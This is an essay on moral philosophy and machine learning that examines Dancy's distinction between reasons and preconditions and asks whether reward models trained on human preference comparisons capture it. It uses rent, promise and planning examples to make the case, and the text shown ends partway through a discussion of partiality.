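# Reasons and preconditions in learned models of human values

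## What reasons, preconditions and learned value models are

Philosophers who write about reasons distinguish facts that count in favour of an act from facts that only have to hold for something else to count in favour of it. Suppose a woman cannot pay her rent and her friend has money to spare. Her need is a reason for him to give her money. His having money to spare is a precondition. If he had only enough for his own rent, her need would no longer be a reason for him to give her money, though it might still be a reason to help in some other way. His spare money is not itself a reason, because it would not count in favour of a gift if she needed nothing.

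The distinction also arises for computer systems that learn what people value from human choices, ratings and verdicts. A verdict on the rent case, such as "he should give her the money", depends on both facts but does not show which one was the reason. This raises the question of whether a system trained on thousands of such verdicts treats the two kinds of fact differently, and whether it needs to. Researchers have rarely studied this directly, and much of the evidence comes from experiments they designed for other purposes.

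### Reasons and the facts around them

A reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. A precondition is a fact that must hold for another fact to be a reason, but that doesn't itself count for or against the act. In *Ethics without Principles* (2004), the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls a reason in favour of an act a "favourer" and a precondition for such a reason an "enabler". His standard example is a promise, which Vorobej (2012) sets out line by line in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*: someone has promised to do something, she did not promise under duress, and she is able to do it, so she ought to do it. The promise is the reason. Her ability is a precondition, because people are able to do many things that they have no reason to do. Dancy counts the lack of duress as a precondition too.

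A disabler is a fact that stops another fact from being a reason. For example, duress stops a promise from being a reason to do what was promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives a more everyday example. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive.

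Saying that someone has no reason at all is a stronger claim than saying that her reason is outweighed. Suppose the woman who promised has to take a child to hospital instead. Her promise is still a reason, and she probably owes somebody an apology, but she has a weightier reason to go to the hospital. If she had promised at gunpoint, the promise would give her no reason at all. In both cases the overall judgement, or verdict, may well be that she need not do what she promised, which is one sign of how little a verdict reveals about the reasons behind it.

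Modifiers are facts that strengthen or weaken a reason without switching it on or off. In Dancy's examples, a woman is in trouble and needs help, which is a reason to help her. The reason is stronger for someone who is the only other person around, and weaker if the trouble is all the woman's own fault. If she were not in trouble, neither fact would give anyone a reason to help her.

Dancy writes that in the absence of the ability, the promise would give no reason to act. Vorobej corrects this wording, because "absence" could mean that the description leaves the ability out or that the person lacks it, and only the lack removes the reason. Similarly, a promise in a story that never mentions duress is still binding. So in a table of cases, a zero for "not mentioned" means something different from a zero for "false".

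He also argues that preconditions and modifiers are both cases of a single relation he calls supplementation, in which a fact that is irrelevant on its own alters how strongly another fact supports the conclusion. If he is right, the finer labels are mostly a convenience, but there is still a difference between facts that support a conclusion themselves and facts that only change how strongly other facts support it. It is not always easy to tell which kind a fact is. Vorobej leaves open whether the fact that a promise was made freely is a precondition or is itself a reason to keep it. If philosophers can classify the same fact either way, other people presumably can too.

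Dancy's clearest example of how much a background fact can matter is about belief rather than action. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he imagines that investigators find the gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to believe that the butler is guilty. The gun also does not look planted. That is no further evidence against the butler, but the existing evidence depends on it, because if the gun did look planted, finding it in his cupboard would be a reason to believe him innocent. Signs of planting would therefore do more than an ordinary disabler, since they would reverse what the gun is evidence for. Dancy compares reasons to actors and background facts to the backstage staff, who make the performance possible but are not in the play.

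### Holism, atomism and principles

The butler case is an instance of holism about reasons, the view that a fact which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite one, in another. Atomism is the opposing view that a fact which is a reason in one case is a reason in every case, and on the same side. A TLS review of Dancy's book describes atomism using Dancy's nickname for it, the "kitchen-scales model", on which each consideration has a fixed weight and one adds the weights to find the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, an entry that Dancy wrote, argues against this model with the example of a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. For someone who knows she has taken it, the fact that a thing looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue, rather than a weak reason to believe that it is red which her knowledge of the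 drug outweighs.

Atomists can reply that the real reason was the whole package all along (a free promise to do something that she is able to do), and that this package counts the same way wherever it occurs. Dancy, who argues from exceptions to principles, thinks the package only guarantees that it contains a reason. There are also positions in between. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's book, distinguishes strong holism, which allows no unvarying reasons, from weak holism, which allows some. Its candidate for an unvarying reason is that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, which seems always to count against the act.

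Holism is a view about how reasons behave, whereas moral particularism is a view about principles. Particularism holds that moral thought and judgement do not depend on a suitable supply of moral principles, and generalism holds that they do. *Ethics without Principles* (Chappell 2005), a review of the book of that name, takes this as a claim about moral thinking done well, since people can think about morality somehow without any principles. Dancy used to argue from holism to particularism, but he told Marshall that Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever had persuaded him that holism does not entail particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample of their sort in its account of Kant. Arguably, for Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the act is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. That fact is a reason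 with a precondition, and a strict principle governs both. Similarly, a machine can use a fixed formula that gives a fact weight in some cases and none in others.

### Training a reward model

Value learning is any method that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. For language models, the usual tool is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score an output or a course of action. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes reward models that output a number from "generative" ones that write a critique. Generative models have become more popular recently, but numerical scores are still the most common format, and the theory is easiest to state for them.

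The training data consist of comparisons. Developers take a prompt, get two answers from a language model, and ask a person which is better. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, in describing the standard recipe, that the judge is often another language model with careful instructions. In the basic set-up the judge returns only a choice, so the record does not contain the facts behind it.

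The reward model is usually a language model too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes how developers add a small final layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r(x,y), the score of answer y to prompt x. A rule that takes its name from two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, then links scores to choices:

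P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the man with money to spare describes his friend's unpaid rent in the prompt and asks what to do. Answer y1 advises him to give her the money, and answer y2 advises him to ignore her. The model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a judge will prefer y1 is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%.

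Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is −log P for the choice the judge made. If the judge preferred y1, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and training moves the scores only slightly further apart. If the judge preferred y2, which the model had given only an 18% chance, the loss is about 1.70 and the correction is much larger. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have produced the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so anything that adds equally to both does not affect them.

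*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, summarizes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It cautions that the rule is deliberately minimal and does not imply that human values really are a single number. Developers nonetheless have a language model produce many answers and use this number to train it towards the ones that score well, so an error in how the reward model weighs a fact can affect the advice that users get. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" partly for this reason.

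Besides comparisons, models can learn values from observed behaviour and from judged cases. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers look for a reward function that would explain a record of what somebody did. An observer who sees the man help his friend in months when he has money, but not in months when he is broke, has to infer what he cares about from that pattern. Lambert regards the general problem as the same one that reward modelling addresses, although the two fields approach it quite differently. A simpler method uses judged cases, in which people read a description of a single act and mark it "right" or "wrong", and a model learns to predict the mark. In their plain form, all three kinds of data record what somebody chose or concluded, but not which facts were reasons.

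### Interaction and average effect

Anything a model has learned about reasons and preconditions must show in how its scores depend on the facts. Here are an imaginary model's scores for the advice to give money in the four possible cases of the rent example.

| | He has no money to spare | He has money to spare |
|---|---|---|
| She needs nothing | 0 | 0 |
| She needs money | 0 | 4 |

An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature on a score depends on another feature. In the table, his having money to spare adds 4 to the score if she is in need and nothing if she is not. The score is 4 × N × M, where N is 1 if she is in need and 0 if not, and M is 1 if he has money to spare and 0 if not.

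The average effect of a feature is the change in score from switching it on, averaged over the cases in a dataset. If the friend is in need in half the cases, the average effect of spare money is 2. If she is in need in nine cases out of ten, it is 3.6, although the model and the values in it are the same. So a precondition can have a large average effect without counting in favour of anything, and the size of the effect depends partly on which cases the dataset contains.

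The formula 4 × N × M also stays the same when N and M are swapped, so these four scores do not mark her need as the reason and his money as the precondition. An interaction shows that at least one of the facts works through the other, but not which one. Modifiers produce interactions too, of a recognisably different shape. If her need scores 4 by itself and 6 when nobody else is around to help, the second fact changes the size of an effect that already existed without it. In *Interactive causes and causal selection*, Frühstückl makes a similar distinction among causes in ecology, between interactions that enable a mechanism to operate and interactions that modify what it does.

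Some scoring rules cannot represent interactions. The simplest formula in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) scores an answer on each of several features, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This is the kitchen-scales model in algebra. Fitting such a sum to the four cases above by least squares, counting each case once, gives −1 + 2N + 2M. The advice to give then scores 3 when both facts hold and 1 when either holds alone, so a gift to a friend who needs nothing gains 2 points merely because the giver has cash. The sum therefore treats having the money, which is a precondition, as a reason to give. One solution is to choose features that already include the interaction ("recommends help that the user can afford"), which is possible where a language model scores the features. Another is to replace the sum with a network that reads the whole prompt and answer.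 Such a network can represent an interaction, but it will not necessarily learn the right one in training.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a formula halfway between the two. For a mathematical argument, it assumes that the true reward is a sum of single attributes and products of pairs of attributes. This is an assumption, not a finding about what people value. The formula can represent a reason with one precondition, but a promise that has to be both free and possible to keep would need a product of three attributes. The formula's attributes take the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which can make its coefficients misleading. With this coding, and with n and m in place of N and M, the table above becomes 1 + n + m + nm. His money now has its own term, exactly as large as the term for her need, although every score is the same. Reading a model's values off its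 coefficients therefore requires knowing how the features were coded.

### Three kinds of feature

Most work on what reward models get wrong concerns spurious features rather than reasons or preconditions. A spurious feature correlates with judges' verdicts in the data but plays no part in them. If the answers judges prefer also happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the content of a prompt and answer into causal factors, which hold the information that the reward should depend on, and spurious factors, such as length or a bias towards some style. On this account, a sound reward model's score does not change when only the spurious factors change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses the same division and sets every coefficient that involves a spurious attribute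 to zero.

Reasons and preconditions both belong on the causal side, since the right verdict depends on both. But they ought to affect the score differently, and this gives three kinds of feature to tell apart:

- A change in a reason should move the score wherever its preconditions hold.
- A change in a precondition should move the score only where the reason that depends on it is present.
- A change in a spurious feature should not move the score at all.

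Modifiers go with preconditions here, because they too act only through a reason.

A two-way division makes one of these failures easy to miss. A reward model could ignore length and style entirely and still favour advice to spend money simply because the user has plenty of it, treating a precondition as a reason. The opposite error is to treat the precondition as noise because being well off is not itself a reason to give. A model with this error would advise people to give away money they need for rent. Neither study was designed to look for such mistakes, so their two-way division bears on the distinction between reasons and preconditions only by inference.

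It is still unsettled whether reward models and other systems trained on human judgements keep reasons and preconditions apart, whether they need to, how anyone could check, and what goes wrong in new cases when they do not. One view is that a value model must keep them apart, because otherwise it will misjudge cases that combine the facts in unfamiliar ways. A second is that how a model sorts the facts does not matter if its verdicts are correct. A third, more optimistic view is that a network learns the distinction from cases alone, much as people might learn moral words by finding a pattern common to the cases or by comparing them with typical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* contrasts these two accounts of how people learn. A fourth view is that verdicts on cases carry too little information for a network to learn the distinction, so developers have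 to build it into the model or ask the human judges to draw it.

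## The view that a value model must keep reasons and preconditions apart

On this view, a model can give the right verdicts in familiar cases and still go wrong later because it has confused a reason with a precondition. Most of the arguments for this view come from philosophers who were writing about people, so they apply to value models only by inference. These philosophers make a good case that reasons and preconditions behave differently. The claim that a model must represent this difference goes further, and is easiest to defend for a system that makes plans.

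### The argument from exceptions

Dancy told Marshall that he used the distinction to block a common defence of moral principles. When somebody proposes a principle of the form "All F acts are wrong", Dancy offers a counterexample, an act that is F and G but not wrong. The defender then amends the principle to "All acts that are F and not G are wrong".

McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, mention Dancy's point that some games require players to lie, and that there may be no reason against lying in them. If F is being a lie and G is being a move in such a game, the amended principle is that all lies outside such games are wrong.

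Dancy has two replies to the amendment. The first is that the process might go on indefinitely. Surprise parties, for example, would require another clause, and more might follow. The second is that the amended principle treats "not G" as relevant in the same way as F, which it may not be. Being outside a game is only a precondition for the lie to count against the remark. It doesn't itself count against the remark, since most of what people say outside games is fine.

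A scoring rule that adds up fixed weights makes this mistake. In the rent example, it raised a gift's score just because the giver had cash, and here it would lower an honest remark's score just because nobody was playing a game.

The first reply is more contestable than the second. Chappell asks what a particularist should say about a reason that counts against every imaginable killing of an innocent person and that nothing could disable. Either this is an astonishing coincidence or a rule explains it, and that rule would be a moral principle. McNaughton and Rawling also think that some reasons hold everywhere. They argue that the fact that an act would cause someone else undeserved harm always counts against it, even when it also counts in favour (because, say, a blackmailer will otherwise harm several people). They think that whenever there is a moral reason not to lie, there is also a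 universal reason of this kind, such as harm to an innocent person or a breach of fidelity. If so, the exceptions to "lying is wrong" may be endless only because lying is not the basic wrong in these cases. They concede that they have no argument that moral thought needs universal reasons.

Dancy's alternative is the "default reason", a fact that is a reason unless something prevents it from being one. If lying works like this, the fact that a remark is a lie counts against it without further explanation, but we need to explain why it doesn't when the lie is a harmless one in a game.

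The second reply doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out, because we can ask what role "not G" plays even if there is only one exception. But the reply does not show that the amended principle gives a wrong verdict on any case. Somebody who only wants to know which acts are wrong could accept everything Dancy says about "not G" and go on using the principle.

McNaughton and Rawling give an example in which the roles matter more in practice. On a winter's day in Moscow, the cold is a reason for a visitor to wear a coat, because a coat would prevent discomfort. It is also a reason not to wear one, because going without would impress his hosts. The same fact counts both ways, and a different background fact enables each reason. If the two reasons are equally strong, a model that has learned only their net effect will treat the cold as irrelevant. If the hosts then cancel, the model will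 fail to predict that the visitor should now wear his coat. A model that had learned how the effect of the cold depends on the hosts would get this right, whether or not it represented preconditions separately.

### Preconditions in explanations

A second argument is about explaining verdicts. In *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, Väyrynen examines the philosopher Bradford Skow's general theory of why-questions. On Skow's theory, a complete answer to "Why is this so?" lists all the reasons why it is so, and nothing else. In the simplest version of the theory, each reason is either a cause of the fact being explained or a ground of it, meaning a fact that makes it the case.

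Väyrynen asks how this theory can classify the fact that a person is able to do what she ought to do. This fact does not seem to be one of the reasons why she ought to do it, since people can do many things they have no reason to do. If it were, anyone who knew that she ought to do something would already know one of the reasons why, before hearing anything about promises or needs, which seems wrong.

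Skow could answer that her ability is a higher-level reason, a reason why her promise is a reason. Väyrynen thinks other facts better explain why the promise is a reason, such as the fact that promises create legitimate expectations. Her ability seems more like a background condition for the promise to be a reason and for the expectations to explain why it is one. He adds the formal objection that causing and grounding run in only one direction, whereas two facts can each be a precondition for the other. In an example he takes from Shlomit Cohen, the footballer Gareth Bale's being a good forward enables Cristiano Ronaldo to be one, and vice versa.

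Skow could also leave preconditions out of the answer, perhaps because the question takes them for granted. That might work for ability, but it works less well for the view that pleasure makes an experience good only if the pleasure isn't vicious. Someone can ask why an experience's being pleasant makes it good without assuming that the pleasure isn't vicious, so that condition seems to belong somewhere in the answer. Väyrynen leaves open whether complete answers may contain preconditions that are not reasons, or whether a list of reasons may be complete only when the right background conditions hold. He doesn't assume that holism is true, only that a general theory of explanation should have room for preconditions in case there are any.

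This matters for reward models because many of the answers they score contain explanations. Suppose the man with the hard-up friend asks a chatbot why he ought to give her money. "Because she can't pay her rent" is a good answer, and "because you have money to spare" is an odd one. If he asks instead why her rent should be his problem when his equally fond brother is excused, his spare money may be the right thing to mention. Väyrynen makes a similar point about Sue, who has promised to rake the leaves. If somebody who knows about the promise asks why it means that she ought to rake them, "She is able to do it" can be an appropriate reply. A reward model that scored the friend's need and the man's spare money equally as explanations would misjudge some of these answers, even if it was always right about whether he should pay.

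A fixed list of facts to treat only as preconditions would not help the model, because a fact that is usually a precondition can sometimes be a reason. Väyrynen cites Dancy's example that, for someone who has been unable to move for a while, the fact that she can now flex her arm may itself be a reason to flex it.

### Enabling as supplementation

The four scores for the rent example in the previous section fitted the formula 4 × N × M, which stays the same if her need (N) and his spare money (M) change places. Vorobej has a definition that does not. One premise, P, supplements another premise, Q, in an argument for a conclusion when three conditions hold:

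- P on its own is irrelevant to the conclusion.
- Q on its own is relevant to it.
- P and Q together support the conclusion more strongly than Q alone.

Her need is a reason for him to give, and his spare money supplements that reason. The relation doesn't hold in reverse, because his having spare money is not by itself a reason to give anything to anyone. On Vorobej's account, a precondition strengthens the case for the conclusion by ruling out one way the reason could fail. Learning that the man has money to spare removes the worry that he can't afford the gift.

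The definition uses the phrase "on its own" to distinguish a reason from a precondition. The phrase means that the argument doesn't mention the other premise, not that the other premise is false. If she has no need or the man has no spare money, the remaining fact doesn't support giving. The two facts therefore differ in the support they provide only when a description leaves one of them out. This suggests testing a model that reads text by describing her need without mentioning his finances, then his finances without mentioning her need, and comparing the scores for advising him to give.

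Frequencies in the training data could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model computes 4 × N × M, where N is her need and M is his money, and fills in a missing fact with its average in the training data. If friends in the data have money to spare in 80% of cases and are in need in 10%, her need alone scores 3.2 and his money alone scores 0.4. If the frequencies were reversed, his money would look like the reason. In neither case does the model distinguish reasons from preconditions. Dancy insists that exceptions to moral rules are moral exceptions, not statistical ones, and this test could not tell the two apart unless the experimenter also varied how common each fact was.

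Supplementation also groups together things that an agent may need to separate. Dancy's argument about the promise has a further premise, that there is no greater reason not to do what was promised. Dancy calls this a different style of enabler, since the promise remains a reason even when a greater one defeats it. Vorobej replies that no new basic relation is necessary, because this premise too either is a reason itself or supplements the promise. That may be right as an account of how premises support a conclusion, but an agent also needs to know whether a greater reason has outweighed a promise or duress has cancelled it, because only the outweighed promise is likely to call for an apology.

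### Plans that change the situation

In most of these examples, the agent takes its situation as given and decides what to do. The distinction is more useful to an agent that can change its situation, as in the following hypothetical example.

Suppose the woman can't pay her rent and her friend has no money to spare. Her need may still be a reason for him to supply the missing precondition if he can, for example by taking extra shifts so that he can help her next month. This derived reason depends on her need and would disappear if her sister paid the rent first. Now suppose he has plenty of money but she needs nothing. A reason to help is now missing, and he has no reason to supply one by getting her sacked.

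Two imaginary planning systems show how a model could fail to capture this. One assigns 4 to any outcome in which he has met her need with a gift, and 0 to every other outcome. The other assigns −4 to any outcome in which she has an unmet need, and 0 to the rest. For simplicity, we assume he can't make the gift without spare money, so telling him to give when he has none changes nothing. In all four situations, both systems then assign the same gain to telling him to give, which is 4 points when she is in need and he has money, and 0 otherwise. The systems differ when a plan can change the situation first.

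| Starting point and plan | Gain if a met need is worth 4 | Gain if an unmet need costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| She needs money and he has none to spare: he earns some and gives it to her | 4 | 4 |
| He has money and she needs nothing: he puts her in need and then gives her money | 4 | 0 |

The first system assigns value to need and help together, so it values the results of both plans equally. If getting her sacked took one phone call and earning the money took a month of weekends, it would rank the phone call higher. The second system assigns no value to the phone call. No verdict about whether he should give, in any of the four fixed situations, could have distinguished the two systems.

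This is probably the best argument for the view, but it supports a slightly different claim. The second system doesn't label anything a "reason" or "precondition". It makes the better plan because it assigns better values to outcomes. Those values are still not good enough, since her unmet need would also disappear if she died, so a designer would have to give her death a very low value of its own.

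Labels alone would not be enough for a planner either. "Secure the preconditions and don't create the reasons" is a poor rule, because many preconditions give nobody a reason to secure them. A promise counts only if nobody forced it, but a woman who promised at gunpoint has no reason to arrange to make the promise again freely. An investigator who finds the gun in the butler's cupboard has no reason to make it count as evidence by removing signs that it was planted. In the rent case, money is worth earning because it is a means of meeting an existing need. Some reasons, though, do seem worth creating. A film's being good is a reason to watch it, and people also have reason to make good films. So a planner needs to know which facts are worth bringing about as well as which ones count in favour of acts.

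### Reasons that hold only on a condition

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, offers a theory of when a reason to respond to something is not also a reason to bring it about. His subject is population ethics, which deals with creating people. Many people think there is a strong moral reason not to create a child whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create a child just because its life would be happy. Frick defends this pair of judgements, known as the procreation asymmetry, by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence.

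Frick's doctoral dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), contains the longer version of the argument. In it, he attacks what he calls the Transfer Thesis, which says that if there is reason to give more of some good to those who already exist, there is also reason to create new individuals who will have it. The planning system that valued met needs similarly treated a new need that could be met as just as good as an old one.

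Frick compares creating people with making promises. Suppose he is deciding whether to promise to walk a neighbour's dog tomorrow. If he promises, he has a reason to avoid breaking the promise. If he doesn't, there is no promise to keep or break. So knowing that he would break the promise is a reason not to make it, but knowing that he would keep it is no reason to make it. Prudence works similarly. A climber on Everest needs a working oxygen mask. Not having one is a reason to stay at home, but having one is no reason to climb Everest.

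The logic depends on where the word "reason" goes. If we say "If I promise, I have a reason to keep the promise", I have the reason only once I've promised, so it can't explain why I should avoid making a promise I am bound to break. Frick prefers "I have a reason to make sure that, if I promise, I keep the promise", which gives me a reason before I promise anything. He adds two rules, following earlier work by Patricia Greenspan. If it is now unalterable that I have promised, I have an unconditional reason to keep the promise. If it is unalterable that I won't keep it, I have an unconditional reason not to promise. Neither rule gives me a reason to promise merely because I would keep my word.

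Frick's conditions differ from Dancy's enablers. Frick treats making a promise as the condition for having a reason to keep it, while Dancy treats the promise as the reason and the ability to keep it as a precondition. Frick's theory is therefore more useful for deciding which facts an agent should try to bring about than for sorting facts into roles.

Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, argues that the comparison with promises doesn't support Frick's conclusion about people. If someone is going to bring a friend cookies anyway, in many circumstances promising them beforehand does no more good than just turning up with them. Aaron argues that making and keeping a promise typically has zero value, while making and breaking one has negative value. Someone who wants to bring about as much good as possible will therefore avoid promises she would break and see no point in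 making promises just to keep them, even without conditional reasons. A happy life differs from a kept promise because it is good for the person who lives it. Aaron also points out that Frick's rules cover only what is unalterable, although making a promise that one can foresee breaking already seems bad.

*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion by logic. Wanting "if p, then q" to be true is equivalent to wanting to avoid "p and not q", so Frick's conditional reasons are purely negative. The post accepts this for promises but finds it appalling for people, since it would mean that a good life has no value that could count in favour of creating it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, object that Frick can explain the asymmetry only by relying on a further asymmetry, which he leaves unexplained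 and which in effect restates the first. Frick acknowledges that his notion of a standard that one can fail, but has no reason to go out and meet, is already asymmetrical, so he argues separately that well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round.

A designer of value models can learn from the replies without settling the question about creating people. Frick and Aaron agree that nobody should make promises just to keep them, and Aaron gets this result from ordinary values by assigning zero to a kept promise and a negative number to a broken one. The second planning system treated needs in the same way. So a model can respect at least some conditional reasons without representing them as conditional, if it assigns the right values to outcomes in which the condition never arises. The designer would have to decide whether each thing the model values is more like a kept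 promise or a good film. She can't learn this from judges who have only said whether to keep a given promise or help a given friend.

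## The view that correct verdicts are enough

The second planning system in the rent example made the better plan without labelling any fact as a reason or a precondition. According to the view that correct verdicts are enough, value models in general don't need such labels, because it doesn't matter which facts a model treats as reasons if it judges every case correctly. Most of the arguments for this view come from philosophers replying to Dancy, so they too apply to reward models only by inference.

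### Putting the precondition inside the reason

The simplest argument is the atomist's reply that a complete reason includes its preconditions. In the rent example, the man's complete reason to give is that his friend needs the money and he can spare it. When he can't spare it, he lacks the complete reason, so we don't have to suppose that a reason has stopped being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes views of this kind to Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz.

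*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, applies the idea to Dancy's examples. Borrowing a book from you usually gives me a reason to return it to you, but Dancy thinks it gives me no reason if you stole the book from the library. A defender of complete reasons can answer that my reason was always that I had borrowed a book you rightfully owned.

Dancy has three objections, and the handout answers the first two directly. His first objection is that a reason and a precondition do not always add up to a bigger reason. But the defender never claimed that they do, because she denies that the second fact was a precondition. His second objection is that the complete reason will keep growing as we add preconditions, until it includes nearly everything about the act and is useless for deciding what to do. The handout replies that it is difficult to think of more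 than three or four such facts for any of his examples. His third objection is that even if the growth stops, nothing guaranteed that it would. This may be true, but it supports only a weaker form of holism, on which reasons could vary from case to case even if some never do.

The encyclopedia mentions another worry, from the philosopher Anthony Price. If reasons are large combinations of facts, the same reason may seldom occur twice, and it is harder to claim that people act for reasons at all. The man who helps his friend, for example, is probably thinking about her rent, not his bank balance.

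Even some opponents of particularism reject complete reasons. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, hold that someone's reason to turn up for lunch is that she promised to, not that she promised and can. But they think another part of Dancy's scheme is merely verbal. Suppose an act's giving pleasure is a reason to do it unless the pleasure is sadistic. McKeever and Ridge argue that calling sadism a disabler and calling its absence a precondition are two ways of writing the same thing. This seems right for a table that records whether each pleasure was sadistic. It is less clear for a story that doesn't mention sadism, since a reader who treats sadism as a disabler will presumably count the pleasure as a reason, while one who treats its absence as a precondition might wait to hear more.

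### Ultimate reasons

Crisp makes a different objection in *Ethics without reasons?*, that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons. By the handout's definition, a fact provides a derivative reason for an act if it gives the act some further property that provides a basic reason.

A utilitarian could use this to explain the rent example. Her need is a derivative reason, and the basic reason is that the gift would reduce suffering overall. If the man has money to spare, his gift prevents an eviction. If he has only enough for his own rent, the gift only changes which of them loses a home. The basic reason is present in the first case and absent in the second, and it never counts against giving.

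However, her need makes the gift reduce suffering only in combination with his spare money. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* argues that, in most of Dancy's examples, the appeal to basic reasons works only if we let a fact be just part of what makes the further property hold, and that the appeal then relies on complete reasons after all.

Crisp also argues that if justifying an act is like explaining it, we will end up with an atomist conception of reasons. Väyrynen's work on explanation gives some grounds to doubt this, because a complete explanation might include preconditions without turning them into reasons. Harcourt (2007) replies on behalf of the particularists in *Crisp's 'Ethics Without Reasons?'*. He accepts that Dancy's main formulation of holism conflicts with the existence of unvarying reasons, and proposes a better one.

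Hooker (2007) makes the most sweeping claim, suggesting in *Moral particularism and the real world* that Dancy's distinction between reasons, enablers, disablers, intensifiers and attenuators is unnecessary. Hooker's second claim, that even if there is such a distinction it does not entail particularism, is much easier to defend.

### Principles that name their own preconditions

Ridge and McKeever were right that holism does not entail particularism, as Dancy came to accept. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, explains why. For any fact, all the possible cases can be sorted by whether the fact is a reason for an act, a reason against it, or neither. If the fact is a reason for the act in some cases but not in others, it behaves as holism allows. But a rule for sorting the cases can still be free of exceptions, and may even be quite simple.

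One such rule for the rent example is "A friend's need for money is a reason to give her some if you can spare it, but not if you can't." The rule might be false, but it is coherent and includes its own precondition.

Dancy falls back on the claim that, given holism, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists reply that this depends on what makes a principle true. If being good just is being a non-malicious pleasure, then it is no accident that all such pleasures are good.

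Schroeder suspects that Dancy is really targeting the narrower assumption that every reason must derive from something that is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. A theory can be general without this assumption. On one version of divine command theory, every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it. This covers all cases, yet nothing is wrong in its own right, not even disobeying God. Similarly, a single formula could score every case correctly even if no fact had a constant weight in it.

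This supports the view that correct verdicts are enough, but less than it might seem to. The rule about the friend's need still treats her need as the reason and his spare money as a condition on it. Ridge and McKeever's result therefore shows that a fixed formula can preserve the distinction between reasons and conditions, not that we can do without it. To drop the distinction, we need a rule about verdicts that gives the two facts the same role, such as "Other things being equal, give her the money if she needs it and you can spare it."

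### Translating between atomism and holism

If every holist description of someone's values has an atomist equivalent, it's hard to see how a model could go wrong by using one rather than the other. *In the balance* (Fehige 2005), a TLS review of Dancy's book, suggests there may be a "translation theorem" of this kind.

Fehige's example is a person who thinks that pain is bad but that pain for murderers is good. Suppose she gives a murder a value of −10 and pain a value of −2. An atomist can add a value of +3 for the combination. A murder followed by pain for the murderer then comes to −9, slightly better than the −10 for a murder alone. A holist could get the same totals by saying that the murder changes the value of the pain from −2 to +1. He thinks the two camps might then have to argue about which description is more natural, and he doesn't find the answer obvious.

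For cases that consist of a list of true-or-false facts, a translation always exists. Two facts make four possible cases. A starting number, one number for each fact and one for the combination make four adjustable numbers, enough to match any four scores. In the rent example, the atomist assigns 0 to her need, 0 to his spare money and 4 to the combination. The holist assigns 4 to her need when he has money to spare, and 0 when he doesn't. The same method works for longer lists, but it requires 8 numbers for three facts and 1,024 for ten.

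A translation that preserves the totals may still leave something out. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Holism* argues that under any atomist reformulation, we still can't determine the value of a good in isolation. The value of having a child, for example, may depend on whether one has already achieved something similar. Likewise, nobody could arrive at the +3 in Fehige's example by looking at murder and pain separately. This is an objection to working out the value of a whole from its parts, but perhaps not to reward models, since the judges who supply their training data look at whole cases. *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) even defends putting the whole first, arguing that the largest combinations of reasons are fundamental and that the weights of the smaller ones depend on them.

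Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, accepts holism but still holds that reasons are weighed against each other. On his account, every fact that is ever a reason has a default weight. The context then determines the fact's weight in each case, through preconditions, disablers and modifiers. We add up the weights on each side and compare the totals only after this step.

This lets Tucker answer an objection to adding weights. Suppose a benefit to Bert weighs 10 when only Bert can benefit, and likewise for Ernie, but the two benefits together weigh 18. Adding seems to give the wrong answer, because 10 + 10 is 20. Tucker replies that the weight of one benefit depends on whether the other is also available. If each weighs 9 when both are available, adding gives the correct total of 18.

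Tucker proposes to discover default weights by working backwards from judgements about which acts are permissible. This is close to how developers train a reward model on verdicts. But a total of 18 could come from weights of 10 and 8 or from other pairs, so we can't work out the individual weights from the total alone.

His discussion of partiality contains a more serious example. A man can save his wife or two strangers, and most people think he may save his wife. One hypothesis is that their relationship is a separate reason, at least as weighty as another person's life. Another is that the relationship amplifies the reason her welfare already gives him. If each life weighs 1, the first hypothesis gives 1 + 1 and the second could give 2 × 1, so the two agree.

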